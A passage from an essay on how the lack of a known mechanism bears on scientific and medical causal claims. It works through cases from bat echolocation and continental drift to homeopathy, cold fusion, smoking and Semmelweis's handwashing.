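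The possibility of closure also limits how strongly a failed search can count against a process. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, if a process operates, its mechanism is beyond us. Then d, the chance that we would find the mechanism if the process operates, can't exceed 0.9, however long or well we search. If we began by giving the process an even chance of operating, failing to find a mechanism can't by itself lower that chance below about 9 per cent.

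### When nobody knows the discovery chance

All of this depends on d, which we rarely have a good way to estimate, because we can't count the mechanisms that nobody has found and can't easily say how hard an unsolved problem is. But often we need only a rough limit. If the process began with an even chance, ignorance of the mechanism can outweigh the experiment that favoured the process 20 to 1 only if 1 − d is less than 1/20. A person who dismisses that result because nobody knows how the process works is therefore claiming that d is above 0.95. We can judge whether that claim is believable without knowing the exact value of d.

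If we are unsure of d, we can also use the average of the values we think possible, weighted by how likely we think each is. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.05. The average is 0.475, and the probability that the process operates falls from 0.5 to 0.34. This is higher than 0.29, the midpoint of the two earlier answers, because if the process operates, our failure to explain it is a sign that d was low.

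Dawid and colleagues suggest using track records to judge how many alternatives a theory has, and the same idea could help here. If researchers in a field have usually explained real effects within ten years of discovering them, an effect that has gone unexplained for thirty is more suspicious than it would be in a field where explanations take a century. But an estimate of d based on textbooks would be too high, because they mostly describe processes that somebody has explained, and one based only on famous mysteries would be too low.

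Sometimes even a track record leaves a wide range of possible values for d. If d could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a process that started with an even chance of being real could now have anything from a 9 to a 47 per cent chance. Arguing about its mechanism is then unlikely to settle much, and testing the effect itself is usually more useful.

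## Unknown, refuted and excluded mechanisms

A scientist who says "there is no mechanism" may mean that nobody knows of one, that the one somebody proposed doesn't work, or that none could work. If nobody knows of a mechanism, how much that counts against there being one depends on how likely scientists would be to have found it if it existed. Showing that a proposed mechanism fails doesn't rule out any others. To show that no mechanism could work, a critic needs a premise that also covers mechanisms nobody has thought of yet. Such premises are rare, and critics have sometimes been wrongly sure they had one.

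### How bats avoid walls in the dark

In 1793 the Italian physiologist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that a captive owl crashed into the walls when his candle went out. The zoologist Donald Griffin, in an account that History of Information reprints, writes that Spallanzani then tried bats, which flew well both in the dark and after he had blinded them. But they flew into walls when he put hoods over their heads, according to Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 14.1*, and a hood can cover the ears as well as the eyes.

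The Swiss naturalist Jurine plugged bats' ears with wax, and they could no longer avoid obstacles in the dark. Spallanzani worried that the plugs had merely distressed the bats. As the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar* explains, he therefore made plugs that could hold tiny brass tubes, so that he could compare bats that could hear with bats that couldn't while both wore plugs. The comparison showed that the bats needed their hearing. It also addressed one of Woodward's conditions, that an intervention must not affect the outcome by some other route. Spallanzani also coated bats in varnish and flour paste to dull their sense of touch, and they still flew skilfully.

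Georges Cuvier, one of the most influential zoologists of the time, ridiculed Spallanzani and said that bats used an advanced sense of touch. He had no evidence for this, but the University of Bristol reports that his view prevailed for more than a century. One reason was that few people knew the evidence against it. Griffin notes that only a small part of Spallanzani's work became widely known and much of it stayed unpublished. Another reason was that hearing seemed an unreasonable answer, even to Spallanzani, because flying bats appeared to be silent and there seemed to be nothing for them to listen to.

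That doubt depends on the assumption that people would hear any sound a bat could steer by. People hear nothing above about 20,000 vibrations a second, and most of the calls that bats steer by are higher than that. Zoologists had no instrument to detect such calls until the Harvard physicist George Pierce built one in the twentieth century. Before then, they had almost no chance of discovering the mechanism however carefully they listened, so their failure was almost no reason to doubt the experiments. Nobody could explain how a bat would feel a wall before reaching it either, so Cuvier could not consistently count a missing mechanism against hearing but not against touch.

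In the late 1930s Griffin and Robert Galambos pointed Pierce's detector at flying bats and picked up a stream of ultrasonic pulses. They tied the bats' mouths shut and sealed them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. These bats could hear normally, but they were completely disoriented until a crack opened in the film. So a bat needs both its calls and its ears, because it steers by echoes. *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills* recounts that Sven Dijkgraaf, who had no ultrasonic equipment in German-occupied Holland, reached the same conclusion by repeating Spallanzani's experiments and listening to the faint ticks of passing bats. Some scientists still doubted it. Military sonar was then new, and Science News' *Nature offers inspiration, and occasionally courage* quotes Griffin's recollection that comparing bats to it struck most people as "not only implausible but emotionally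 repugnant".

### Forces too weak to move a continent

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener began to argue that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. This claim is even more modest than an operation claim, because it names no cause. Wegener mentioned currents inside the Earth as a possibility, but wrote that "the time is not yet ripe for an analysis of the causes" (translated by Krill, 2011, in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*). He later proposed two forces anyway. One was a "pole-fleeing" force, a weak effect of the Earth's rotation that pushes continents towards the equator. The other was tidal drag, which he thought pulled the Americas westward.

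The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated how strong these forces are. The geologist Holmes, in *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, reports his results. For tidal drag, the argument runs:

1. To move continents as Wegener supposed, tidal drag would have to be ten thousand million (10¹⁰) times as strong as it is.
2. Drag of that strength would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year.
3. The Earth is still rotating.
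4. So tidal drag does not move the continents.

A rough calculation supports the second step. According to Krill, the drag currently lengthens the day by about a second every 50,000 years. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at that rate the drag would need about 86,400 × 50,000 years, or 4.3 billion years, to stop the Earth's rotation. Drag 10¹⁰ times as strong would stop it in about five months.

Jeffreys found that the pole-fleeing force is at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre. That is 500 pascals, roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water, and crushing granite takes more than 100 million pascals. Wegener thought that the rock under the continents flowed like a fluid over long periods, and even a tiny force can eventually move something through a fluid. Jeffreys allowed for this, but found that the rock is so viscous that the force could not move the crust in any reasonable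 time.

Geologists still accept these results, which refute Wegener's mechanism. But the results concern only two forces, so they count against drift only if no other force could have caused it. Holmes argued instead that if forces from outside are too weak, the main forces must arise within the Earth. He added that early in the Earth's history, when the rock below flowed more easily, the pole-fleeing force should have arranged the continents symmetrically about the equator. They are not arranged that way now, so he inferred that something else has moved them. He proposed that heat from radioactive elements makes the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly and carry the continents with it.

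Jeffreys went further than his calculations allowed. In 1924 he called continental drift "impossible", according to Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020), arguing that a small force can't push a continent across a sea floor that resists strongly enough to raise mountains. But Dewey (2015), in *A harbinger of plate tectonics*, points out that this argument assumed weak continents ploughing through a strong ocean floor. Continents and ocean floor both ride on moving plates, so Jeffreys had excluded only one way for a continent to move.

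The historian Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects as "false" the common textbook explanation that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism. Geologists debated possible mechanisms at length, and many thought Holmes had found the right one, but American opposition did not soften. Oreskes gives three other reasons for that opposition. American geologists valued weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and they thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for support. They feared that if continents had moved, geologists could no longer use the present to interpret the past. They also relied on a model in which mountains stand high because the crust beneath them is less dense, not because it is thicker. Drift would have squeezed the crust and thickened it in places, which conflicted with the model. Because the model predicted surface gravity across the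 United States very precisely, they kept it and rejected drift.

The ice ages suggest an argument from consistency for the same conclusion. Scientists accepted many phenomena, including ice ages, before they could fully explain them, according to the test-preparation site KMF, summarising the geologist Anthony Hallam. A geologist who accepted that ice had covered northern Europe without knowing why the climate cooled could not reject drift merely because its cause was unknown. This is a good reply to a geologist who objects only on that ground. It doesn't work against Jeffreys, who thought he knew something that ruled out drift and knew of nothing comparable that ruled out the ice ages.

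Oreskes may understate the part that mechanisms played. Krill describes circular reasoning among Wegener's critics. They rejected his geological evidence because they knew of no force that could move continents, and they saw no point in looking for one because they thought the evidence was worthless. Anyone who reasons this way counts the same ignorance twice, against both the claim and the evidence for it.

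Geologists changed their minds after new evidence showed that the continents had moved. In the 1950s, studies of magnetism in old rocks pointed to moving continents. In 1965 Edward Bullard and two colleagues used a computer to fit the continents around the Atlantic together at the edges of their continental shelves. Dewey emphasises that they kept the question of whether the continents had moved entirely separate from what had moved them. By 1966 researchers had also confirmed that the sea floor carries parallel magnetic stripes, as expected if new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards while the Earth's magnetic field keeps reversing. Geologists now accept Holmes's circulating rock, in broad outline, as the cause.

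### Remedies with no molecules left in them

Homeopathy is a much better case for exclusion. Homeopaths label a remedy 30C when they have diluted the original substance a hundredfold thirty times in a row, which dilutes it by a factor of 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰. A mole of any substance contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. If they start with one mole, the same volume of the finished remedy contains, on average,

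6 × 10²³ / 10⁶⁰ = 6 × 10⁻³⁷ molecules.

The chance that it contains at least one molecule is therefore about 6 in 10³⁷. If the volume is a litre, a patient would have to drink about 1.7 × 10³⁶ litres, more than a trillion times the volume of the Earth, to expect to swallow one molecule. The expected number of molecules fell below one at the twelfth dilution.

This argument excludes every mechanism in which molecules of the original substance act on the patient, including mechanisms nobody has thought of. Unlike Jeffreys's argument, it doesn't depend on how the molecules might act, because none are left. Its only premises are that matter consists of molecules, that a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ of them, and that the dilution was thorough. It doesn't apply to weak dilutions, which can contain plenty of the substance, and it doesn't exclude the possibility that a patient feels better because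 she expects to.

Homeopaths can reply that the water keeps an imprint of what was once dissolved in it. In 1988 the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that an antibody solution still affected white blood cells after being diluted until no antibody molecules remained. The journal sent investigators to his laboratory, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters did not know which tubes had contained antibodies.

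The case against an imprint has to come from what chemists know about water, because the dilution arithmetic does not exclude one. The bonds between water molecules rearrange in less than a trillionth of a second, which leaves nothing obvious to hold an imprint for months. The water would also have to keep an imprint of the remedy but of nothing else it had ever touched, and sugar pills would have to keep that imprint after the water dried. These are strong reasons to think an imprint very improbable, but they are weaker than the argument from counting molecules, because a chemist can't list every way water might hold information.

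### Experiments on seeing the future

Precognition is knowledge of future events that a person could not have inferred or been told about. In 2011 the American psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on it in *Feeling the Future*, with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 students repeatedly saw two curtains on a screen and chose the one they thought had a picture behind it. The computer picked the picture's position at random only after the student had chosen. The students were right 53.1 per cent of the time for erotic pictures, against the 50 per cent expected by chance, and did no better than chance for other pictures. In two other experiments, students recalled more of the words they later practised, after the memory test, than of the words they did not. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

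Critics answered that Bem had explored his data in many ways, which makes a significant result easy to get by chance, and that the statistical evidence was weaker than it looked. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French repeated one of the memory experiments three times in 2012 and found no effect. In the same year Jeff Galak and colleagues reported seven memory experiments with more than 3,000 participants and an average effect close to zero. Bem and three colleagues then combined 90 experiments, including his own, and found a small effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance. But combining experiments does not remove their flaws, and the combined effect will be too large if researchers published their successes more often than their failures.

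In a 2023 study, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues tried to avoid these problems. Believers and sceptics agreed on the design in advance, and ten laboratories repeated Bem's experiment with erotic pictures. Participants were right in 49.89 per cent of nearly 38,000 guesses. With that many guesses, chance typically shifts the success rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so a true rate of 53 per cent would almost certainly have shown up.

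Some psychologists think these experiments were unnecessary. In 2018 Etzel Cardeña reviewed the evidence for precognition, telepathy and similar effects in *American Psychologist*. He concluded that it was about as good as the evidence for accepted findings in psychology, and he pointed to ideas in physics that might leave room for such effects. Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied in the same journal that the claims "cannot be true". They argued that precognition would violate the direction of time, the laws of thermodynamics, the inverse-square law and the principle that causes come before their effects. They thought any data in its favour must therefore result from error, and they declined to examine the data Cardeña had reviewed.

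Some of their reasons are much better than others. The inverse-square law describes influences that spread out evenly in all directions from a point, and nobody has shown that precognition would have to be one of those. The order of cause and effect is a stronger objection, since every well-tested process runs from earlier to later. Cardeña can answer that most of the basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, and that some solutions of general relativity contain paths that lead back into the past. These points show that physics does not strictly exclude precognition. They don't show that physics makes it likely, and they provide no way for a picture that a computer has not yet selected to affect a student's choice of curtain.

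Reber and Alcock would be right to ignore the data only if the probability of precognition were exactly zero. If it is very small, the data still matter, though perhaps not much. Suppose the odds are 1 to a million, and that experiments of a certain kind give a false positive one time in 20. Even if they always detected precognition when it was real, a positive result would multiply the odds by only 20, to 1 to 50,000. To believe in precognition after that, we would need experiments that rarely give false positives, rather than more experiments of the same kind.

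The American chemist George Price had used a similar argument in *Science* in 1955. He accepted that the best experiments on extrasensory perception, including those of the British researcher Samuel Soal, were too successful to be due to chance, but he thought it was incompatible with modern science. Following Hume's essay on miracles, he asked whether it was more likely that nature had departed from its laws or that someone had cheated, and he described several ways Soal could have cheated.

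The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven replied to Price in the same journal in 1956. They said that his argument needed two premises, that extrasensory perception is incompatible with modern science and that modern science is complete and correct, and that he had defended only the first. He did need a second premise, but theirs is stronger than necessary. Physics is incomplete, yet it still excludes an engine that puts out more energy than it takes in. Price needed only the relevant parts of science to be correct, and complete enough to cover the case. But nobody could say with confidence which parts were relevant, because nobody had proposed a definite way for extrasensory perception to work.

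Price apologised to Soal in 1972. Six years later, Betty Markwick found strong evidence that Soal had manipulated his data. So Price was right to take fraud seriously, but this doesn't show that his argument from incompatibility was sound.

### Heat without neutrons

When someone proposes a definite mechanism, critics can look for its by-products. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, so that deuterium collected inside a palladium rod. They reported several watts more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

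Physicists had studied deuterium fusion for decades. Two deuterium nuclei produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton the other half. Each reaction releases an average of about 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second, which would release more than 800 billion neutrons. Anyone who worked for a few hours beside a cell producing that much heat by fusion would probably have died. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, and critics soon disputed that measurement.

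So the known reaction did not produce the heat. Fleischmann and Pons agreed, and attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. This process would have to bring nuclei together even though their positive charges repel each other, which should almost never happen at room temperature. Deuterium nuclei are also normally further apart in palladium than in deuterium gas. The process would also have to release its energy as heat without the neutrons or gamma rays that physicists expect. These difficulties do not strictly exclude it, but each makes it less likely.

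Cold fusion was then in much the same position as continental drift after Jeffreys had refuted Wegener's forces. But geologists also had matching coastlines, fossils and rocks, which needed an explanation whatever forces Wegener proposed. The evidence for cold fusion was the reported heat, and most laboratories that tried to reproduce it found none. In 2019 a group funded by Google reported that several years of careful attempts had found no sign of the effect.

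### The age of the Sun

Unknown nuclear processes do sometimes turn out to be real. In the first edition of the *Origin of Species*, in 1859, Charles Darwin estimated that a valley in southern England had taken 300 million years to wear away. In March 1862 the physicist William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, published an essay arguing that the Sun could not have been shining for so long. COVE's *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* describes it as half of an attack on Darwin's timescale, with the other half a paper on the cooling of the Earth. Thomson's argument about the Sun was roughly this:

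1. The Sun gives off a known amount of energy every year, and that energy has to come from somewhere.
2. If the Sun were burning like a fire, its fuel would have lasted only a few thousand years.
3. The largest other source is the heat produced when the Sun's matter fell together under gravity. This would have supplied at least 10 million years of sunshine, and perhaps 50 or 100 million.
4. There is no other source large enough to matter.
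5. So the Sun has almost certainly not been shining for 500 million years.

Modern figures support the third step. If the Sun were equally dense throughout, matter falling together to form it would have released (3/5)GM²/R, or about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, where M is its mass and R its radius. The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the supply would last about 19 million years. The Sun is denser at the centre, which increases the total, and Thomson allowed for this.

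Lord Kelvin's 1862 essay *On the Age of the Sun's Heat*, which he reprinted in 1889, ends with a warning that within some millions of years the Sun will be too faint to keep people alive, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He applied this caveat only to the Sun's future. But a source unknown in 1862 could already have been heating the Sun for a billion years, so he should also have applied the caveat to his claim that the Sun had "almost certain[ly]" not lit the Earth for 500 million years.

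The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin found this gap in 1899. He asked whether physicists knew enough about the inside of the atom to rule out enormous stores of energy there, and they did not. In 1939 Hans Bethe explained that the Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. Kragh (2016) quotes the Swedish physicist Oskar Klein's remark that this solved the riddle of how the Sun could shine "without exhausting its source". Fusing a tenth of the Sun's hydrogen releases enough energy to keep it shining for about 10 billion years, more than twice the 4.5 billion years that AIP's *Kelvin Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth* gives as the Earth's age.

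Thomson's argument relied on conservation of energy, a correct law that physicists still use. The law implied that the Sun had an energy source, but not that Thomson's list of sources was complete. By contrast, the law rules out any engine that puts out more energy than it takes in, whatever its parts, because it also covers sources and mechanisms that nobody has discovered. An exclusion made by eliminating the items on a list is only as reliable as the list, and good evidence that the process operates is also evidence that the list is incomplete. Geologists had some evidence of this kind against Thomson, though Darwin's estimate was a poor example and he dropped it from later editions.

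### Remembered and forgotten claims

People who defend a claim that nobody can explain often cite Spallanzani and Wegener, who were right despite their critics. They usually also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues in Vienna wash their hands. Krill opens his history of continental drift with a 1918 quotation in which a movement's opponents first ignore it, then ridicule it, attack it, and finally build monuments to it.

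People tend to forget rejected claims that turn out to be false, so the remembered cases are a biased sample. Suppose that scientists reject 1,000 claims for lack of a mechanism, that 20 of them are true, and that historians remember 15 of the true ones, because they make good stories, but only 15 of the 980 false ones. Half of the remembered claims are then true, compared with 2 per cent of all the rejected claims. A reader who judged the next such claim by the remembered cases would overestimate its chance of being true by a factor of 25.

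Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. They often cite N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and that many of his colleagues also believed they had seen. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a prism from the apparatus, and the observers kept reporting the rays. A list of N-rays, Benveniste's antibodies and cold fusion would suggest that unexplained effects are never real. Both lists also omit any true claims that scientists rejected and nobody has revived, because we still think those claims are false.

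Individual cases can show that a pattern of reasoning sometimes fails, as Thomson's estimate does for exclusions that depend on a list of known sources. But we can't estimate p, the probability that a claim is true before we consider its missing mechanism, from cases that writers chose for their outcomes. To estimate p, someone would have to pick the claims before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every unexplained effect reported in a journal in 1900 and counting how many later researchers confirmed.

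## Causal claims in medicine without a known mechanism

Doctors can often test an unexplained treatment directly, so they rarely have to judge it by how similar claims have turned out. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who receives the treatment and then compare the groups. Such a trial is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so it can show that a treatment makes a difference without showing how. But doctors and philosophers disagree about whether such statistics are ever enough by themselves to establish that a treatment works.

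### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that statistics are normally not enough. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), Williamson gives their thesis roughly this form. To establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally needs to establish two things:

1. The supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated.
2. Some mechanism explains instances of the effect in terms of the cause, and can account for the correlation.

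"Appropriately correlated" means that A and B remain correlated after researchers control for every other factor C that might plausibly link them, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C). "Normally" allows exceptions, such as a death caused by a doctor's failure to treat, where no mechanism can start from the missing treatment. To "establish" a claim, researchers must be confident enough to use it as evidence for other claims, and must not expect later findings to overturn it. Doctors can sensibly act on a claim before it is established if acting takes few resources or waiting is dangerous.

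The second condition requires only that *some* mechanism exists, and having evidence of this requires much less than knowing what the mechanism is. Surgeons in 1850 had excellent evidence that some mechanism led from ether to insensibility, but almost no idea what it was. In *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) make a corresponding distinction between clinical and mechanistic studies. A clinical study measures the cause and effect together, and can indirectly support the claim that a mechanism connects them. A mechanistic study, such as an experiment on cells, provides evidence of the mechanism's features.

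The main argument for the thesis is short:

1. A correlation between A and B can arise in many ways. B may cause A, something else may cause both, researchers may have treated or measured the groups differently, or it may be a coincidence.
2. If A really does cause B, some mechanism leads from A to B.
3. So nobody has established that A causes B without also establishing that such a mechanism exists.

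This is reasonable, but researchers can't tell from it what evidence to collect. Someone who proves that a parcel came from Paris also proves that it travelled by some route, even if she never investigated the route. Similarly, if "A causes B" implies that there is a mechanism, then evidence that establishes the causal claim also establishes that a mechanism exists. The thesis makes a practical difference only if researchers need evidence about the mechanism in addition to their statistics.

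Evidence about mechanisms sometimes settles whether a substance causes a disease. Williamson describes how the International Agency for Research on Cancer assessed aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs. In 2002 the agency had evidence that the herbs cause cancer, but not enough human evidence to show that the acid itself was responsible. When it looked again some years later, the human studies had barely changed, but the laboratory evidence about mechanisms had become strong, and the agency could treat the acid as an established cause. This case doesn't show that every causal claim needs such evidence.

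### Hill and the black box

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, whose studies with Richard Doll had linked smoking to lung cancer, didn't think that an unknown mechanism justified doubting a causal claim. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal, including how strong it is, whether the disease becomes more common as the dose rises, and whether the causal claim is biologically plausible. Plausibility helps, Hill wrote, but it is "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because it "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day". He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous that a ship's passenger might catch typhus from the vermin on sick people's bodies, although body lice do carry the disease.

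Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with one and a fraction of one expected from national death rates. Deaths from causes other than cancer were close to normal, at 67 against an expected 72. The extra cancers occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes, and no man who started work after the refinery made certain changes in 1923 had developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill thought the figures proved a grave industrial hazard. Any other explanation would have to account for why the extra cancers were limited to two parts of the body and to men in certain jobs, and why nasal cancer had not developed in men who started after 1923.

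The next item on Hill's list was coherence, which means that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with what is known about the disease. A claim can be coherent even if no one knows of a suitable mechanism, which is the concern of plausibility. Someone who follows Hill can therefore accept that refinery work caused cancer and still be suspicious of a remedy that contains no molecules of its active ingredient.

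In *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, Russo and Williamson (2010) say that doctors typically need both evidence of mechanisms and evidence that the cause makes a difference. They claim Hill as support, sorting most of his nine considerations into evidence of mechanisms, such as plausibility and coherence, and evidence of difference-making, such as strength and dose, and counting experiments as both. But Hill wrote that none of the nine was indispensable.

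*Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, makes a stronger claim, that Hill did not think a trial result was enough by itself. Its example is the trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that he helped to design. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not. But tuberculosis bacteria can become resistant to streptomycin, and after five years 32 of the treated patients and 35 of the others had died. Knowledge of resistance was a good reason to doubt that the drug would cure patients permanently, but not to doubt that it had kept some of them alive for six months, which is what the trial had tested.

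Studying exposures and diseases without knowing what connects them is often called black box epidemiology. The philosopher Alex Broadbent has defended it, and Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of evidence-based medicine, has argued that establishing a cause does not require reasoning about mechanisms. Stegenga, in *Evidence of effectiveness*, sets out two arguments for this view. One is that if the best trials suggest that a drug works, we should simply believe them. The other is that doctors understand the body so incompletely that reasoning about its mechanisms often misleads them. For example, doctors once bled patients with psychosis because they blamed the illness on too much blood and yellow bile.

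A more recent example is the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which rested on the plausible idea that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that nobody had properly examined the evidence for the mechanism, and that doctors had little more than a persuasive story. That seems right, but persuasive stories are common. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, observe that many researchers describe a possible mechanism at length because they assume that having one is somehow related to the quality of their work. If researchers can nearly always think of a mechanism, whether or not the effect is real, then thinking of one is very weak evidence of the effect. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*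 adds that plausibility is relevant to whether A causes B but a poor guide to whether a study of A and B is sound.

### Counterexamples and weaker versions

Howick's counterexamples to the thesis include aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, all of which doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. Williamson doubts that doctors relied only on comparative studies in these cases, but he accepts that such studies can sometimes be enough. Suppose that several large, well-conducted trials all find a big effect, that researchers have ruled out bias, coincidence and other explanations, and that nothing they know makes a mechanism impossible. They can then conclude that some mechanism exists, even if they can't describe it. This is consistent with the thesis, because the trials have established both the correlation and the existence of a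 mechanism.

Howick gets most of what he wanted from this reply, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how often trials are good enough. Williamson thinks they very rarely are. Stegenga objects that if a trial can itself count as evidence of a mechanism, the thesis leads to much the same methods as its rival. He takes evidence of a mechanism to be information about the steps between cause and effect, and argues that it matters because it affects how probable a claim was before the trial.

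In a trial published in 2001, someone prayed in the year 2000 for a randomly chosen half of a group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. That half turned out to have had shorter stays. Almost nobody concludes that the prayers worked, because the stays had ended years before anyone prayed. By contrast, people are sure that parachutes slow a fall without asking for a randomised trial.

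Stegenga then argues that even those who rely on trials need to reason about mechanisms. A trial can settle a question only if the claim was neither almost certain nor almost impossible beforehand, and he thinks judging this means considering what is known about mechanisms, even if nothing is known. This is true in a weak sense. When James Lind gave oranges and lemons to sailors with scurvy in 1747, he needed some reason to think fruit might affect illness, but he didn't need to know about vitamins. It was enough that what people ate often affected their health and that nothing he knew ruled out a cure.

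Smoking is a more difficult case for the thesis. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody had traced the steps from smoke to tumour. Hill reported that, among British doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers a year and 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, about 32 times the rate. Sceptics suggested that some inherited trait made people both smoke and develop cancer.

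In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues published a way to test this suggestion. Suppose that smoking is harmless and the trait causes the cancers. The trait produces the biggest difference between the groups if only people who have it get cancer. Each group's death rate is then proportional to the share of its members with the trait. So to produce a 32-fold difference, the trait must be at least 32 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. If more than about 3 per cent of non-smokers had it, more than 100 per cent of heavy smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. The test can be applied without knowing how smoke affects the lungs.

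The philosopher Donald Gillies concludes that the thesis is too strong. He proposes that a mechanism need only be plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports its existence. Smoking passes this test because scientists knew that smoke contains many chemicals, that smokers inhale them, and that some chemicals cause cancer. The case of the nickel refiners probably passes too, since men breathe in whatever is in the air around them. Gillies's condition is sensible, but so easy to meet that it may rule out little except claims that already conflict with what we know.

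The weaker version also seems to conflict with a reason for holding the original version. Russo and Williamson think that causal claims in medicine explain things by pointing to mechanisms. If so, "smoking causes cancer" implies that a mechanism exists, and a person can hardly have established the claim while regarding the mechanism as merely plausible. But defenders of the thesis can distinguish the evidence a person needs to establish a causal claim from what she can conclude once she has established it. Before 1962, doctors needed evidence that made a mechanism plausible. Once they had established that smoking causes cancer, they could infer that there was one. This answers the objection, but the original version then only describes what follows from a causal claim, and gives nobody a reason to wait for laboratory results before accepting the claim.

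Some critics reject any general requirement for evidence of a mechanism. Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, objects that it leads to an endless regress. He adds that experimenters discover mechanisms by correlating what they change with what happens next, so evidence of mechanisms cannot support correlations wholly independently. He argues this for the social sciences and does not claim to have shown it for medicine, but doctors also learn about mechanisms from experiments.

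### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Both sides also appeal to Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternating days. Doctors and medical students ran one, and midwives ran the other. Many more women died in the doctors' clinic, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth.

| Period | First clinic: deaths / births | Second clinic: deaths / births |
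|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 / 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 / 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 / 3,219 (1.3%) |

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him with a knife during an autopsy. The changes in his body resembled those in the women who had died. Semmelweis realised that doctors and students often went straight from autopsies to deliveries, whereas midwives did no autopsies. In May he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In April, 57 of 312 women had died there, or 18 per cent. In June 6 of 268 died, and in July 3 of 250.

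Monthly rates had always varied, so two good months would not have proved much. But the improvement lasted through 1848, and the gap between the clinics disappeared. Because the day determined which clinic admitted a woman, the first clinic is unlikely to have received the weaker women by chance for years and then suddenly stopped.

Many doctors were still unconvinced. Russo and Williamson attribute this to Semmelweis having statistics but no acceptable mechanism, and say that doctors were persuaded only when the germ theory of disease supplied one. Louis Pasteur reported the bacteria responsible in 1879, 14 years after Semmelweis died. Some objections at the time fit this account. The Danish obstetrician Carl Levy argued in 1848 that a fatal infection takes more than a homeopathic dose of poison, and that students could not carry enough of it under their fingernails. His argument is sensible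 for poisons, which don't increase once in the body, but bacteria multiply there, so he had excluded only one kind of mechanism.

Semmelweis did propose a mechanism, however. He thought that particles of decaying matter entered a woman's blood and made her ill. The historian and philosopher Raphael Scholl has argued that he also looked for evidence of it, including in experiments on rabbits. The resistance he met has other explanations. Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861, and he called some of his critics murderers. Early reports gave the impression that he blamed only corpses, which could not explain childbed fever in places where nobody did autopsies. Later he insisted that decaying matter caused every case, which his figures could not prove. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues that some of his opponents had good reasons to doubt him, and that the usual story of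 blind prejudice is a myth.

These accounts are partly compatible, since different doctors may have had different reasons. But even if all of them had rejected handwashing for lack of a mechanism, we would learn only how they reasoned. Stegenga, who otherwise defends a modest role for mechanisms, agrees with the other side here that the doctors should have accepted the figures. If the first clinic had matched the second clinic's death rate from 1841 to 1846, about 1,200 fewer women would have died. Handwashing takes little effort, so doctors had good reason to do it even if they thought the causal claim was unproven.

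### Lithium

Psychiatrists have been quicker to accept lithium as a treatment for bipolar disorder. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered its effect in 1949 while testing a mistaken theory that a toxic substance in the body caused mania. He injected guinea pigs with urine and then with lithium salts, which he first chose because they dissolve well. The lithium made the animals unusually calm, possibly because the dose was slightly poisonous. Cade then gave it to ten patients with mania and reported that they all improved.

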